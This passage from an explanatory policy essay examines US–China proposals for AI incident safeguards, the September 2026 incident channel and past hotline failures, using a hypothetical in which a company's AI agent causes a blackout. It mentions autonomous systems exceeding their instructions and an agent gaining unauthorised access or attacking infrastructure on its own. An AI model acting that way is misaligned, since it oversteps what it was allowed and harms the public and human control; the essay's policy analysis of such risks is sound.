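Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for such cases shortly before the September summit. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the proposals, which neither government has publicly endorsed.

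Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to start any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. Her rule would stop the escalation when automated defences begin to attack each other's servers, because software could not disable a radar relay without an officer's approval. It would not stop the company's agent, which had no authority to attack anything. It also would not stop A's intelligence service from breaking into B's nuclear networks during the crisis, because people in A would have approved that.

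If A's armed forces had accepted the rule and one of their own systems then attacked B's radar, A would be admitting that it broke the rule by saying "nobody ordered it". B could hold A responsible without proving that anyone ordered the attack.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines against an AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. The first would protect the last step before nuclear war, which people already control. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare. If A had accepted a ban on attacking power grids, deliberately causing a blackout would also damage its reputation for keeping agreements, so B would have slightly more reason to consider that A had not ordered it.

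Jiang calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which could help B interpret A's explanation. Suppose an officer in A approves a list of targets in the morning and leaves software to attack them overnight. A might call this human control while B considers it an AI acting alone. Without a shared definition, both governments could use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy, and B might later mistake A's honest explanation for a lie.

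His third idea is a military hotline for AI incidents, which governments would use after an intruder is discovered but before they decide to put forces on alert. One government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last of these may be the most useful, because A can truthfully say it in the first hour, before anyone has read the logs, and B can give A time without yet having to believe an explanation.

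### The channel announced in September 2026

On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. China published its account the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ in small ways:

| | White House | Chinese government |
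|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", which the Chinese text avoids. The difference would matter if someone later argued that a simple program guessing passwords was not super intelligence and so did not need reporting. China's account of the meeting added that AI must stay under human control, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The article classes the arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. It notes that they include no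 means of enforcement or verification. The arrangements would let A make its claim quickly but give B no new way to check it.

Neither text defines an incident. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold would produce many more notices, and some officials might stop reading them. But it would also give each government a record of how candid the other had been about small incidents, which it could consult when a large one occurred. Under Chan's threshold, B might have no such record, because A's first message could be about something as serious as a city losing power.

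It is also unclear who would receive the message. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first talks, just before the summit, took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. But the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI in Beijing, and several agencies share responsibility for it in Washington. A warning about a radar network could reach trade officials but not the officers guarding the network, much as Norway's notice never reached the Russian radar crews. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might reduce this danger. Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly go to both leaders.

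Progress since then has been slow. In a November speech, more than six weeks after the two countries announced the channel, Bessent said that they "are establishing" it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The exchange could help B judge whether an agent was capable of breaking into its grid unaided, but not whether it had done so.

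Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump spoke of expanding cooperation on AI. It gives no date for opening the channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. New American restrictions on AI chips had added to the friction between them.

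### Whether anyone would answer

The United States and China have a hotline for military crises, but it failed in February 2023. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship blown off course. Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down off South Carolina. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, then asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused. A Chinese spokesman said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

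China's explanation may have been half true. The Pentagon continued to describe the balloon as built for spying but later said that it had collected no intelligence while over the United States, and some American officials thought the wind had blown it off its intended route. China's false account of the balloon's purpose made its possibly honest account of the route harder to believe. A's president could make the same mistake by concealing an embarrassing detail, such as a contract between the company and A's navy, while otherwise describing the blackout accurately.

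Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has doubts about the existing hotline, The Straits Times reports, and cites the refused calls of 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Junior officers have little freedom to say anything in the meantime.

The effect on the grid case depends on whether China is the source of the blackout or its victim. If an agent from a Chinese company caused the blackout, the early warning that would do most to support Beijing's claim that the agent acted alone might arrive only after the other government had accused it. If the blackout was in China, Washington could send its warning in time, but the officials who received it might not reply, leaving the Americans unable to tell whether anyone in authority had seen it.

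A written notice that needs no reply would avoid part of this difficulty. Triolo suggests that technical staff could run the channel, and each government could authorise them beforehand to report an intrusion and send the addresses of the machines involved. Staff could do this while their leaders were still deciding what to say. But they could not vouch for their own intelligence services, so someone in a position to know would still have to state that nobody had ordered the attack.
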